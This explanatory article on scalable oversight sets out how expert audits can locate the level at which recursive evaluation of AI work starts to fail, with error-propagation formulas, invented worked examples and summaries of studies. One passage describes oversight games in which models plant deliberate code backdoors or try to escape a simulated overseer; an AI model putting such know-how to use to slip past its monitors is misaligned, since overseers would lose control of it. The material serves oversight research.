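# Finding the level at which recursive evaluation starts to fail, from expert audits

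## Recursive evaluation, its levels and the expert audit

Recursive evaluation is a method for judging AI work that is too long, too technical or too unfamiliar for a person to judge alone. People judge the work with help from AI assistants trained on human judgments of simpler work. People made some of those earlier judgments with help from earlier assistants. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise systems whose output people cannot readily check.

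A chain like this can go wrong at any point, and the people at the top may not notice because they see the original material only through their assistants. One remedy is to have qualified experts judge a sample of items again at every level and track how often they disagree with the first verdict. A jump in disagreement should show where the process begins to fail. No published study appears to carry out this whole procedure on a recursive evaluator, but the parts exist separately in research on oversight and on monitoring AI judges, in sequential statistics (testing data as they arrive), and in quality control in factories and hospitals.

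### Recursive reward modeling

The best-known design is recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which people give feedback on what an AI agent does, for instance by saying which of two outcomes they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns by trial and error to score well with the reward model. This depends on people being able to tell a good outcome from a bad one, and often they can't, for example when the outcome is a page of machine code or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem show up years later.

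The recursive version begins with an agent $A_1$ that people train by direct feedback. At step $k$, the previous agent $A_{k-1}$ helps people evaluate what $A_k$ does, and their assisted feedback trains $A_k$. The help can be a summary, background information, or the answer to a sub-problem that the person has separated out. People divide up the evaluation this way, not the work being evaluated. If $A_k$ writes a report, $A_{k-1}$ helps a reader judge whether the report is any good but does not write part of it.

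When people use recursive evaluation to judge a research report of several hundred pages, they first compare short summaries with the few pages they cover. They can do this without AI help, and their verdicts are used to train a page summarizer. With page summaries, they can judge a summary of a whole chapter without reading the chapter. They then use chapter summaries to judge critiques of a chapter's argument, critiques to judge a review of one of the report's main findings, and reviews to judge the report. A person at that last step may not have read any of the report's pages.

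Leike and colleagues assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and they required each helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to evaluate. They also pointed out that the helpers' tasks must together cover the whole evaluation. If nobody checks the report's statistics, the next agent can get them wrong in whatever way raises its score. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the idea among its open research directions in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* and describes it more briefly: start with an imperfect training signal R, use assistants trained on R to construct a better signal R′, and repeat.

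### Whether mistakes grow on the way up

The important question for anyone planning an audit is whether the mistakes of $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger mistakes in $A_k$, or whether training can dampen them, for instance by using several agents or by training agents to look for such mistakes. Leike and colleagues left this question open, but remarked that if the accumulated error is bounded, one could show that the whole hierarchy is aligned with an argument like mathematical induction. The first agent is good enough because people judged it directly, and if a good enough agent at one step always yields a good enough agent at the next, then all of them are good enough.

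The bound has to keep error from growing without limit as steps are added, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose each step adds 5 percentage points of fresh error and passes on $b$ times the error below it, so that $e_k = 5 + b\,e_{k-1}$, starting from $e_1 = 5$. With $b = 0.5$, the error over the first five steps is 5, 7.5, 8.8, 9.4 and 9.7, and it never reaches 10 however many steps follow. With $b = 1.2$, which is possible if one bad summary misleads several later judgments, the error is 5, 11, 18.2, 26.8 and 37.2. The induction holds only in the first case, and the method's design doesn't determine in advance which case applies.

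*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on solving problems by dividing them, considers the strict case in which every task must be right. Splitting a problem into three parts, and each part into three again, for four rounds in total, gives a tree of 121 tasks. To keep the overall error to 1%, each task can have an error rate of at most 0.01/121, or about one in 12,000. Recursion without checks therefore gets less reliable with depth, while an informative check on every task makes any depth feasible. A few hundred expert audits could never confirm an error rate that low. But requiring every task to be right is harsh, since a person who reads ten summaries can often spot the one that does not fit, and audits can at least reveal a level where errors are common.

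In the nearest thing to a full-scale trial, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize passages of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. They noted that this counts as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are seen as help in judging the higher ones. An average book came to about 200 passages. Working on small tasks saved a lot of time, because a labeler (a person hired to judge and write summaries) needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than fifty times as long as one of the small tasks took.

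Labelers who had read the book rated the final summaries markedly lower than labelers rated summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating through the tree. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler one step up, who has the summary but not the novel, can hardly catch that mistake. The drop in ratings doesn't cleanly measure accumulation, however, because labelers at the single steps compared each summary only with the text directly beneath it, while those rating the final summaries judged them against the whole book.

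There is also some evidence that judging gets easier at higher levels, at least for the first few. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 participants answer exam questions, critique pairs of answers, critique pairs of those critiques, and then critique pairs of the second-order critiques. When people judged other people's work on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for plain answers to 83%, 91% and 94% for the three orders of critique. Much of that gain came from extra effort alone, because a majority vote among seven plain answers, which takes about as much work as one third-order critique, reached 86%. When AI models produced the answers and lower critiques, accuracy rose up to the second order and then fell slightly at the third, in both mathematics and English reading. These drops are weak evidence that people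 start to fail at the third order, because the accuracies are all multiples of 1/64 and each drop amounts to between one and three questions.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a whole chain would hold. In their version a trusted weaker model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system of chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

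$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a player who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues had language models play four oversight games against each other. From the results they estimated how skill on each side of each game rises with a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that rests on users' votes. Then they calculated the chance that oversight succeeds at every step when the first overseer and the final system stand 400 general points apart, using the best number of steps for each game.

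| Game | The overseer's job | Modeled success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two AI debaters have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping over five rounds | 9.4% |

These success rates were calculated from a model rather than measured by auditing a sample of verdicts. The AI models tested, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The experiments covered single steps, and the calculation multiplies the steps' probabilities together, although Engels and colleagues concede that dependencies between real steps could compound or attenuate errors. Debate looks much safer than the other three games mainly because a judge who picks a side at random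 is right half the time. The other three games' success rates are within about four percentage points of each other. The fitted lines are better evidence that the task matters. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more from general ability than the overseer did, while in Debate the overseer gained more. An evaluator that is reliable at some level on one kind of work may therefore well fail at the same level on another.

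Experts have not become more confident since. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider it unclear whether recursive reward modeling works for research tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some of the smaller questions remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose uncertainties are correlated. Disagreement among experts also affects the audit, because it makes one expert's dissent weaker evidence that the original verdict was wrong.

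### Levels, audits and disagreement

A *level* is one layer of the evaluation. At level 1, people judge without AI help. At each higher level $k$, they have help from level $k-1$. An *assisted judgment* is a verdict that a person reaches with such help, or that a model trained on such verdicts produces. At level 1, the unassisted human verdict is used instead.

Leike and colleagues also number from the bottom, but the literature is not consistent. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which describes a search for errors in AI-written solutions, puts the whole solution at depth zero and its fragments deeper. Wu and colleagues use both directions, counting height up from the passages and depth down from the finished summary. In an evaluation with five complete levels, depth $d$ is level $5-d$, so "depth 1" and "level 4" name the same layer. A finding that errors get worse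 with depth may therefore concern the bottom of the tree.

An *expert audit* is an independent second judgment of a sampled item by a qualified person with more time or better access to the source. If experts audit $n_k$ items at level $k$ and disagree with the assisted judgment on $D_k$ of them, the level's *disagreement rate* is $D_k/n_k$.

The *failing level* is the lowest level whose own error rate, corrected for the experts' mistakes, exceeds a limit that the operators fixed in advance. A level's own errors are the wrong judgments it makes even though the material from below was sound. The definition uses the lowest such level because every level above it may be working from bad material. The limit must be fixed in advance because anyone who has already seen the counts can set it to make whichever level they like pass or fail.

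A high disagreement rate does not by itself identify a failing level, because the level's own errors are only one of several possible causes. A level can also inherit errors from the material below it. In the checks behind *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test set for AI reviewers of scientific papers, a late processing step had an error rate of 47% after imperfect earlier steps and 31% after clean ones, though harder papers explain part of that gap. The experts may also be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) excludes this possibility by assuming that an auditor always corrects an error.

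The remaining cause is a harder mix of tasks. Suppose experts disagree with 5% of verdicts on easy items and 25% on hard ones. If three quarters of the items are easy, the overall rate is 10%. If three quarters are hard, it is 20%, even though the rates for easy and hard items haven't changed. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), a study of how often a further AI pass repairs wrong answers or spoils right ones, reports the same effect in synthetic tests. Changing the proportions of tasks of different depths changed the overall result while the rates within each group stayed fixed. Predicting from each group's own rates cut the average prediction error from 0.071 to 0.038.

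### An example with five levels

Suppose an organization evaluates long research reports in the five steps described earlier, and experts audit 200 randomly chosen judgments at each level. The figures are invented.

| Level | What people judge | Audits | Disagreements | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary of a few pages | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | Summary of a chapter | 200 | 22 | 11% |
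| 3 | Critique of a chapter's argument | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 4 | Review of a main finding | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| 5 | The whole report | 200 | 46 | 23% |

These are *same-inputs audits*, in which the expert has more time than the first judge but sees only what that judge saw. At level 4, both see the review of the finding and the critiques from level 3, but not the chapters themselves. A false but plausible critique can therefore mislead both people, in which case the audit finds no disagreement. A muddled critique may lead them to disagree, as Wu and colleagues saw when labelers agreed less with one another about less coherent summaries.

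The rate rises by about one point per level over the first three levels. It then jumps nine points at level 4 and rises only two more at level 5, so the main change seems to occur at level 4. It is unclear whether level 4 is failing. The people and assistants there may be making more mistakes of their own, but findings may also be harder to review than chapters, or the experts themselves may struggle with them. With 200 audits per level, some of the jump could also be chance.

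## Separating a level's own errors from errors passed up to it

The share of wrong verdicts can rise with each level even if people and assistants do their own part equally well at every level, because each level inherits errors from the one below. To find the failing level, an auditor has to separate the errors a level adds from those it inherits.

### Error that rises at a constant own error rate

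Let $e_k$ be the share of judgments at level $k$ that are wrong for any reason. Let $q$ be the own error rate, the share of judgments based on sound material that are wrong. Let $r$ be the chance that an error in the material spoils a judgment that would otherwise have been right.

In a share $q$ of cases, the people and assistants at level $k$ make a mistake of their own. In the remaining $1-q$ they would have got it right, but the material is wrong with probability $e_{k-1}$, and wrong material misleads them with probability $r$. Adding the two gives

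$$e_k = q + (1-q)\,r\,e_{k-1}$$

Level 1 has nothing below it, so $e_1 = q$. With an own error rate of 5% at every level and $r = 80\%$, the errors build up like this:

| Level | Own errors | Inherited errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 10.6% | 15.6% |

The total error rate triples from level 1 to level 5, although the people at level 5 work no worse than those at level 1. About two thirds of the wrong judgments at level 5 result from errors passed up from lower levels.

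With constant $q$ and $r$, each rise in the total error rate is 0.76 times the one before it (3.8 points, then 2.9, 2.2 and 1.7), and the total approaches 20.8% as levels are added. A rise bigger than the previous one suggests that $q$ or $r$ has changed. Suppose the own error rate is 15% at level 4 and 5% everywhere else. The total is then 22.9% at level 4 and 22.4% at level 5, so the two levels look about equally bad. But reducing level 4's own error rate to 5% would lower the total at level 5 to 15.6%, while eliminating level 5's own errors would lower it only to 18.4%.

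This formula rests on several assumptions that a real evaluator may break. It treats every judgment as simply right or wrong, gives each judgment a single input, and assumes that the material has the same error rate as the judgments one level down. In recursive reward modeling, those judgments train an assistant, which produces the material. Training may average out the random errors of individual judges, but it will reproduce the errors they share.

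The formula also lets errors travel only from one level to the next. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a study of language models with a stored memory, errors faded from the models' ordinary answers, but traces stayed in the memory and a targeted question could bring them out. Similarly, when people evaluate a long report, a false page summary might do no harm to the chapter summary but resurface at level 5 if the assistant there can look up the page summaries. In Wu and colleagues' book summarizer, errors could also spread between summaries in the same layer of the tree, because the model saw earlier ones when it wrote a new one.

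The assumption that $q$ is constant is doubtful for some AI assistants. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models keep a running total of numbers over many turns, and replaced a chosen share of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total properly, whether or not the starting total was right. The more errors they planted in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. An assistant that is prone to the effect repeats errors passed up to it and also makes new ones because of them, and an audit can easily mistake the new ones for the level's own errors.

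### Judgments with several inputs

Most judgments rest on more than one piece of material. In Wu and colleagues' summary tree, the first step above the text combined 10 to 13 summaries, and the steps above that combined up to eight. If each of $n$ inputs is wrong independently of the others, and any wrong one can spoil the judgment, the formula becomes

$$e_k = q + (1-q)\left[1-(1-r\,e_{k-1})^n\right]$$

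With three inputs and the same 5% and 80% as before, the total error rises from 5.0% at the first level to 16.0%, 36.9%, 66.8% and 90.4% at the next four. Inherited errors alone can make such an evaluator unreliable, even if the people at every level still introduce errors only 5% of the time.

The opposite happens when the inputs cover the same ground and can correct one another. If a judgment is at risk only when at least two of its three inputs are wrong, the total hardly changes from level to level (5.0, 5.6, 5.7, 5.7 and 5.7%). *RGMem* (2025), which describes a layered memory for AI agents, relies on this effect. In its worked example, a single invented fact about a user never reaches the higher layers because nothing else corroborates it. This protection depends on the inputs having independent errors, and an assistant that writes all of them may well repeat the same mistake in each.

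Wen and colleagues came close to measuring own and inherited error in a recursive evaluator with two inputs. In a version of their experiment in which AI models did all the critiquing, they split the accuracy of each critique by whether its inputs were right. The questions were ones that the model found hard. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model:

| Order of critique | Accuracy, both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
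|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Second | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Third | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |

The own error rate, which is the error rate when both inputs are right, falls from 35.7% to 7.2% at higher orders, but the model also corrects fewer cases in which both inputs are wrong. Both changes would be expected if the model increasingly follows its two inputs when they agree, so the lower own error rate doesn't necessarily mean that it judges better. On hard mathematics questions, its overall accuracy barely changed, from 26.1% to 26.9% and 27.3%. A somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, from the start almost always followed its inputs when they agreed. It was right at least 97% of the time when both inputs were right, at most 1.6% of the time when both were wrong, and a little over half the time when they differed.

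The columns make inheritance look somewhat larger than it is, because harder questions are more likely to produce two wrong inputs. The models are also small and older, and the experiment involved no people. Still, a low own-error rate at a high level is weak evidence of careful judging unless someone also checks what happens when its inputs are bad.

### Same-inputs and from-source audits

A same-inputs audit catches judgments that do not follow from the material, so it mostly measures the level's own errors. It misses results that are "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong", a phrase from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), an analysis of how AI agents fail at long tasks. These results arise when later steps reuse an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, as if it were correct.

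In a *from-source audit*, the expert works from the original material beneath all the levels, here the pages of the research report. This measures the total error $e_k$, including inherited errors, but doesn't identify which level an error came from. At level 1 the two audits are the same, because the pages are the judge's direct input.

At higher levels, a from-source audit costs far more than a same-inputs audit. If the gap is as wide as the one Wu and colleagues found between a whole book and a single task, an organization could do roughly fifty same-inputs audits for the price of one from-source audit. It can spread the cost of reading a report by having the expert who read it audit every judgment about it, at all levels. For their final evaluation, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 books and then rate many summaries of it. But judgments about one report share much of their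 material, so auditing twenty of them gives less information than auditing twenty judgments about different reports.

Wu and colleagues' project in effect contained both kinds of audit, since labelers judged the single steps against their direct input and the finished summaries against the book. Inherited error would explain why the finished summaries scored lower, but the scores are averages, which can't be used to find the step where a particular book summary went wrong. Wu and colleagues considered letting labelers at the single steps consult the book whenever the lower summaries were contradictory or confusing, which they thought might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They decided against it because their models could read only 2,048 tokens (word pieces) at a time, and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

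Disagreement in a same-inputs audit can also rise because the material from below has become more muddled, even if the people at that level are as careful as before. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed less when the summaries they were given were incoherent. They also found that further training on the lowest-level summaries generally improved ratings one level up, where labelers never looked at the book.

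Running both audits on the same items can distinguish these cases. Suppose that in the five-level example, a random 100 of the 200 audited level 4 judgments go to a second expert who has read the research report. This expert decides whether each verdict is right and whether the level 3 critiques behind it were sound. The figures are again invented, and they assume that the experts are always right. A real audit would have to correct for expert errors.

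| Result of the two audits | Critiques sound | Critiques faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts agree with the verdict | 69 | 0 |
| Only the from-source expert disagrees | 0 | 10 |
| Both experts disagree | 16 | 2 |
| Only the same-inputs expert disagrees | 0 | 3 |
| All judgments | 85 | 15 |

Measured against the source, 28 verdicts are wrong. Ten of them are purely inherited: they follow sensibly from the critiques, but the critiques are false. When the critiques were sound, the judges still went wrong in 16 of 85 cases, an own error rate of 18.8%. When the critiques were faulty they went wrong in 12 of 15, or 80%. By the formula, the error rate with faulty material is $q + (1-q)r$, which gives

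$$r = \frac{0.80 - 0.188}{1 - 0.188} \approx 0.75$$

In the last three cases, the judges rejected a faulty critique and reached the right verdict, but the same-inputs expert trusted the critique and marked the verdict wrong. This is why the same-inputs disagreement rate of 21% is slightly higher than the own error rate.

Level 4's own errors therefore account for most of its total error in this example. If its own error rate had been 5%, with the same faulty critiques, its total error would have been about 16% instead of 28%. But the sample is small. The own error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%, and the estimate of $r$ rests on only 15 judgments. Deciding whether a level exceeds its limit requires a proper test.

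Sending only the disputed verdicts to the expert who knows the source saves money but can miss inherited errors. In the example, that expert would review 21 verdicts instead of 100 and see none of the ten inherited errors, because the same-inputs expert had agreed with all of them. The same-inputs audit must also come first or go to someone else, since an expert who has read the report can't forget it. Wu and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when labelers worked through neighboring passages in one sitting and so saw more of the book than the model did.

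### Giving each step a correct history

Experimenters can also replace the faulty material with correct material and see how much of the error remains. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, with AI agents that call software tools in a chain. The researchers had to solve the same measurement problem, but their agents are not evaluators, so the study is only an analogy.

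Each tool turned one number into another, and whether that number was odd or even determined which tool the agent should call next. A step was correct if the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right number. Noorain and colleagues scored every step twice, once with a correct history of the earlier steps and once with the history that the agent had itself produced. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the share of correct steps was:

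| Steps in the task | Correct history | The model's own history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 |

Accuracy with the model's own history falls by 52.6 percentage points between one-step and eight-step tasks. With a correct history, it falls by only 15.7 points, so the model's earlier mistakes account for the other 36.9. In the six-step tasks, the number of errors stayed near 20 at every step when the history was correct. The later steps were not much harder, though they would appear so from the right-hand column alone.

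Stronger models made few errors of any kind on these tasks, and Qwen3.6 27B made none in 298 steps. Short chains can also hide a model's sensitivity to its own earlier mistakes, because a mistake at the final step has no later step to affect. Llama 3.3 70B seemed unaffected by its own mistakes in four-step tasks, where six of its seven errors came at the final step, but in six-step tasks it lost 19% of its accuracy to earlier mistakes. For the same reason, a top level that makes many errors of its own may look harmless until someone adds a level above it.

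A similar comparison on newer models gave the opposite result. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 questions that each take four steps. One of them asks, in effect, who wrote the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), what country he was a citizen of (Ireland), how many committees of three can be formed from seven people (35), and which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). Models got 33.0% of the last steps wrong when they had to use their own earlier answers, and 28.3% wrong when they were given correct ones. Most errors at step four therefore arose at that step, and errors passed up from earlier steps added only 4.7 points.

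The format may explain part of the difference. Gu and colleagues offered four possible answers at each step, so a model with a wrong earlier answer could still pick the right option, whereas there was no recovering from a wrong number in Noorain and colleagues' chains. Access to the original facts doesn't guarantee recovery. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical cases that unfold in stages, with all findings so far shown alongside the earlier diagnoses. The paper still describes the spread of errors as a key obstacle to clinical use when models have to build on their own diagnoses. How much error a level inherits depends on the task and the system, so an organization has to measure it on its own evaluator.

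### How a fixed answer path hides recovery

Noorain and colleagues also hoped to estimate how often an agent recovers after a mistake, but found that their scoring rule made this impossible. The rule compared each step with one fixed sequence of correct numbers. The tools computed those numbers with constants that the agent never saw, so after one wrong step the agent had a different number and could not work out the correct ones. It could return to the sequence only by coincidence, with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 at each step.

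Under the scoring rule, none of the 869 steps that followed a mistake counted as correct. An agent that noticed and corrected a fifth of its mistakes would have scored the same as one that corrected none. Noorain and colleagues still fitted a statistical model to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how badly an earlier mistake damages later steps. The scoring rule makes the answer 1 by construction, but the model gave 0.92 for one agent and 0.73 for another, and all the usual checks on the fit looked fine.

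They fixed this by counting a step as correct if it was the right continuation from the agent's current number, even if that number was wrong. They had stored all of the agents' responses, so they could rescore them without running anything again. Steps with a clean history kept their score of 0.658, as they should. For steps after a mistake, the damage fell from 1 to 0.149 for one agent and 0.316 for the other. A wrong starting number therefore made these agents 15% and 32% less likely to take the next step properly, and the rest of the apparent damage came from the scoring rule. Both estimates are rough, with intervals from 0.02 to 0.27 and from 0.07 to 0.50, and passing the right number to a tool only meant copying one from the previous turn. The new score also has a drawback, because an agent can do well on it and still reach a wrong final answer.

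Scoring a step given the information the agent had is a same-inputs audit. Comparing the step with the correct sequence resembles a from-source audit, but has a flaw that experts should avoid. If an expert wrote reference critiques and a reference review of a finding, then marked down every assisted judgment that departed from them, a single different critique at level 3 would make nearly everything above it count as wrong, including reviews that had caught the problem. It is better to check whether the verdict is true of the research report, however the judge reached it.

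Binary verdicts create the reverse problem. A judge who must accept or reject a finding will still be right fairly often by luck, even when thoroughly misled. So the expert should check the judge's reasons as well as the verdict, and note when a right verdict rests on a false claim.

### A summarizer that scored worse at every height

Wu and colleagues could not tell from their ratings why the last large model they trained on the whole summary tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The new model's ratings were lower at every height. This did not fit the pattern of an earlier model trained on the whole tree, which had lost some quality in the lower summaries and gained some in the higher ones.

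Even so, they could not rule out that the model had improved at the higher levels. It built its higher summaries from its own lower ones, which had become worse, so the higher summaries might have looked worse only because their inputs had changed. A bug in the training code or chance variation between training runs could also explain the drop. The models date from 2021, but the same problem can arise whenever someone updates a model that works at several levels.

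Swapping inputs would have helped locate the fault. In this test, both models write higher-level summaries from the old model's lower-level summaries, then from the new model's. If the new model does at least as well as the old one on identical inputs, the fault lies at a lower level. An organization that replaces its assistants can easily run this test if it has kept some of the old material. It gives the same stored level 3 critiques to the old and new assistants at level 4, and experts compare the resulting judgments without knowing which assistant was used.

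### The audit log

All of these comparisons depend on records that are hard to reconstruct afterwards. For each audited item, the log should contain at least the following:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Everything the judge could see, in the exact version | Repeating the judgment from the same inputs |
| Links to the lower-level items behind each input | Following an error down to where it began |
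| The judge, the version of the assistant, and the date | Telling a change of assistant from a change in the work |
| Type and difficulty of the task, rated before the audit | Comparing like with like |
| The verdict and the reasons for it | Spotting right verdicts with wrong reasons |
| How the item came into the sample | Keeping items that someone picked on suspicion out of the disagreement rate |
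| The expert, the kind of audit, the time it took, and whether the expert knew the first verdict | Checking the experts themselves |
| The expert's verdict, and whether each input was sound | Separating own from inherited errors |
| The expert's rating of how coherent the inputs were | Recognizing disagreement that comes from muddled material |

People are most likely to leave out the entry that records links between items. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examines AI agents that search for sources and write research reports. It uses such links to connect the agents' false claims in a graph, with an arrow from an earlier error to any later one that seems to derive from it. Following the arrows back separates the original errors from their consequences. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the original errors occurred in the first third of the work.

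That study had to infer the arrows afterwards, partly by checking automatically whether one claim implied another. An evaluator can record them as it runs, because the software supplies the summaries each judge sees. A recorded arrow proves only that the judge was given the faulty summary. To find out whether the summary caused the wrong verdict, someone has to correct it and have the judgment repeated, preferably by a person who has not seen the first version.

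## Measuring how often the expert audits are wrong

The two-audit comparison at level 4 assumed that experts are always right. In practice, they misread material and apply standards unevenly. Disputing a sound verdict raises the measured disagreement rate, and accepting a bad one lowers it. An organization needs to know how often experts make these errors at each level separately. The experts' work may also get harder at higher levels, for instance because the material gets more muddled, which lowered agreement among Wu and colleagues' labelers.

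### From disagreement to the judge's error rate

Suppose that every verdict is a yes or a no. Let $a$ be the audit error rate and $j$ the error rate of the judge, meaning the person or model whose verdict is under audit. Suppose also that the expert's mistakes have nothing to do with the judge's. With only two possible verdicts, the two disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so the disagreement rate is

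$$D = a(1-j) + j(1-a)$$

The first term counts sound verdicts that the expert wrongly disputes, and the second counts bad verdicts that the expert catches. When both people are wrong, they agree and the audit finds nothing. Solving for $j$ gives

$$j = \frac{D-a}{1-2a}$$

If experts err 10% of the time, even a level that makes no errors has a disagreement rate of 10%. The raw disagreement rate overstates the judge's error rate whenever the judge is right more than half the time. At $a = 50\%$, the expert is no better than chance, so $D$ is 50% however accurate the judge is, and the formula divides by zero.

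For a same-inputs audit, $j$ is close to the level's own error rate, and for a from-source audit it is the total error rate.

The formula requires a value for $a$, which we can't get by auditing each item only once. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, reach the same conclusion about people who check AI answers. When the checkers' reliability is unknown, one label per answer doesn't determine how many answers are right without further assumptions, repeated labels or adjudication of disputes.

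### Two blind audits of the same item

The most direct remedy is a second expert who audits some of the same items without seeing either of the earlier verdicts. If both experts err at rate $a$, independently of each other, they differ when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens on a share $d = 2a(1-a)$ of items, so

$$a = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

In the five-level example, suppose second experts audit 100 items from levels 1 to 3 and 100 from levels 4 and 5. They disagree with the first experts on 8 items in the lower group and 18 in the upper one. The audit error rate is then about 4.2% at the lower levels and 10% at the upper ones.

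| Level | Disagreement rate | Audit error rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 11% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 12% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 21% | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 10.0% | 16.3% |

The correction shrinks the jump between levels 3 and 4 from 9 points to about 5. Its z-score, which is the jump divided by its standard error, falls from about 2.4 to about 1.2. Chance alone often produces a z-score above 1 but rarely one above 2. The z-score falls so far because the correction also makes the estimates less precise, since dividing by $1-2a$ magnifies the sampling error. At level 4, 200 audits by these experts give about as much precision as 90 by an expert who never errs.

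These figures still treat the estimated audit error rates of 4.2% and 10% as exact. Eight differences in 100 are compatible with an error rate from 2% to 8%, and 18 differences with one from 6% to 16%. With this uncertainty included, the z-score is about 1.0, and the true change from level 3 to level 4 could be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 15. Auditing more items once each would remove only part of this uncertainty. Choi and colleagues point out that more ordinary audits don't reduce the part that comes from estimating human reliability.

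Measuring $a$ at the easy lower levels and using the result everywhere would be a mistake. With an audit error rate of 4.2% at level 4, the corrected jump would be almost 10 points, larger than the raw jump, because the calculation would count the experts' extra mistakes as the judges'.

Second opinions take time that experts could spend on new items. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DEPTHBENCHCAD*, studied a similar trade-off with AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design. Within a fixed budget, they could test each program more thoroughly or test more programs. Going from 4 to 16 tests per program cut the mean squared error of the overall failure rate by 58% for one system, but raised it by 69% for another because far fewer programs got tested. The right number of second opinions likewise depends on whether most of the uncertainty comes from the experts or from the small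 number of items. In the example, second opinions and new items at level 4 are about equally useful.

### When experts miss more errors than they invent

Experts may overlook bad verdicts more often than they dispute sound ones, for instance because the items that misled the judge are hard for everyone. The formula then needs two rates. Let $s$ be the share of wrong verdicts that experts dispute, and $f$ the share of right verdicts that they dispute. Then

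$$D = s\,j + f(1-j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad j = \frac{D-f}{s-f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges. When $s = 1-a$ and $f = a$, the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

A double audit doesn't reveal the difference between the rate at which experts miss wrong verdicts and the rate at which they dispute right ones, and that difference greatly affects the estimate of the judge's error rate. At level 4, the experts dispute 21% of verdicts and differ from each other on 18% of items. These figures fit a judge error rate of 11% if the experts catch every wrong verdict but dispute 11% of the right ones, and an error rate of 37% if they never dispute a right verdict but miss 43%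 of the wrong ones. The estimate of 13.8% depends on the assumption that the experts' two rates are equal.

The direction of the bias can also change with the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of an AI judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The judge would overrate a model that is right 50% of the time, scoring it at 60%, and underrate one that is right 90% of the time, scoring it at 84%.

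The correction works only if $s$ is greater than $f$, which means the expert must do better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition for AI judges. Even when it holds, a small gap makes the result very uncertain, because the variance grows with $1/(s-f)^2$. Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, check other models' answers to questions with images. It was right 70% of the time, but it accepted 84% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 44 points that multiplies the variance by about five. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately. It finds that PPI++, a method that relies less on the judge's labels when they are uninformative, degrades more gradually as the judge gets worse.

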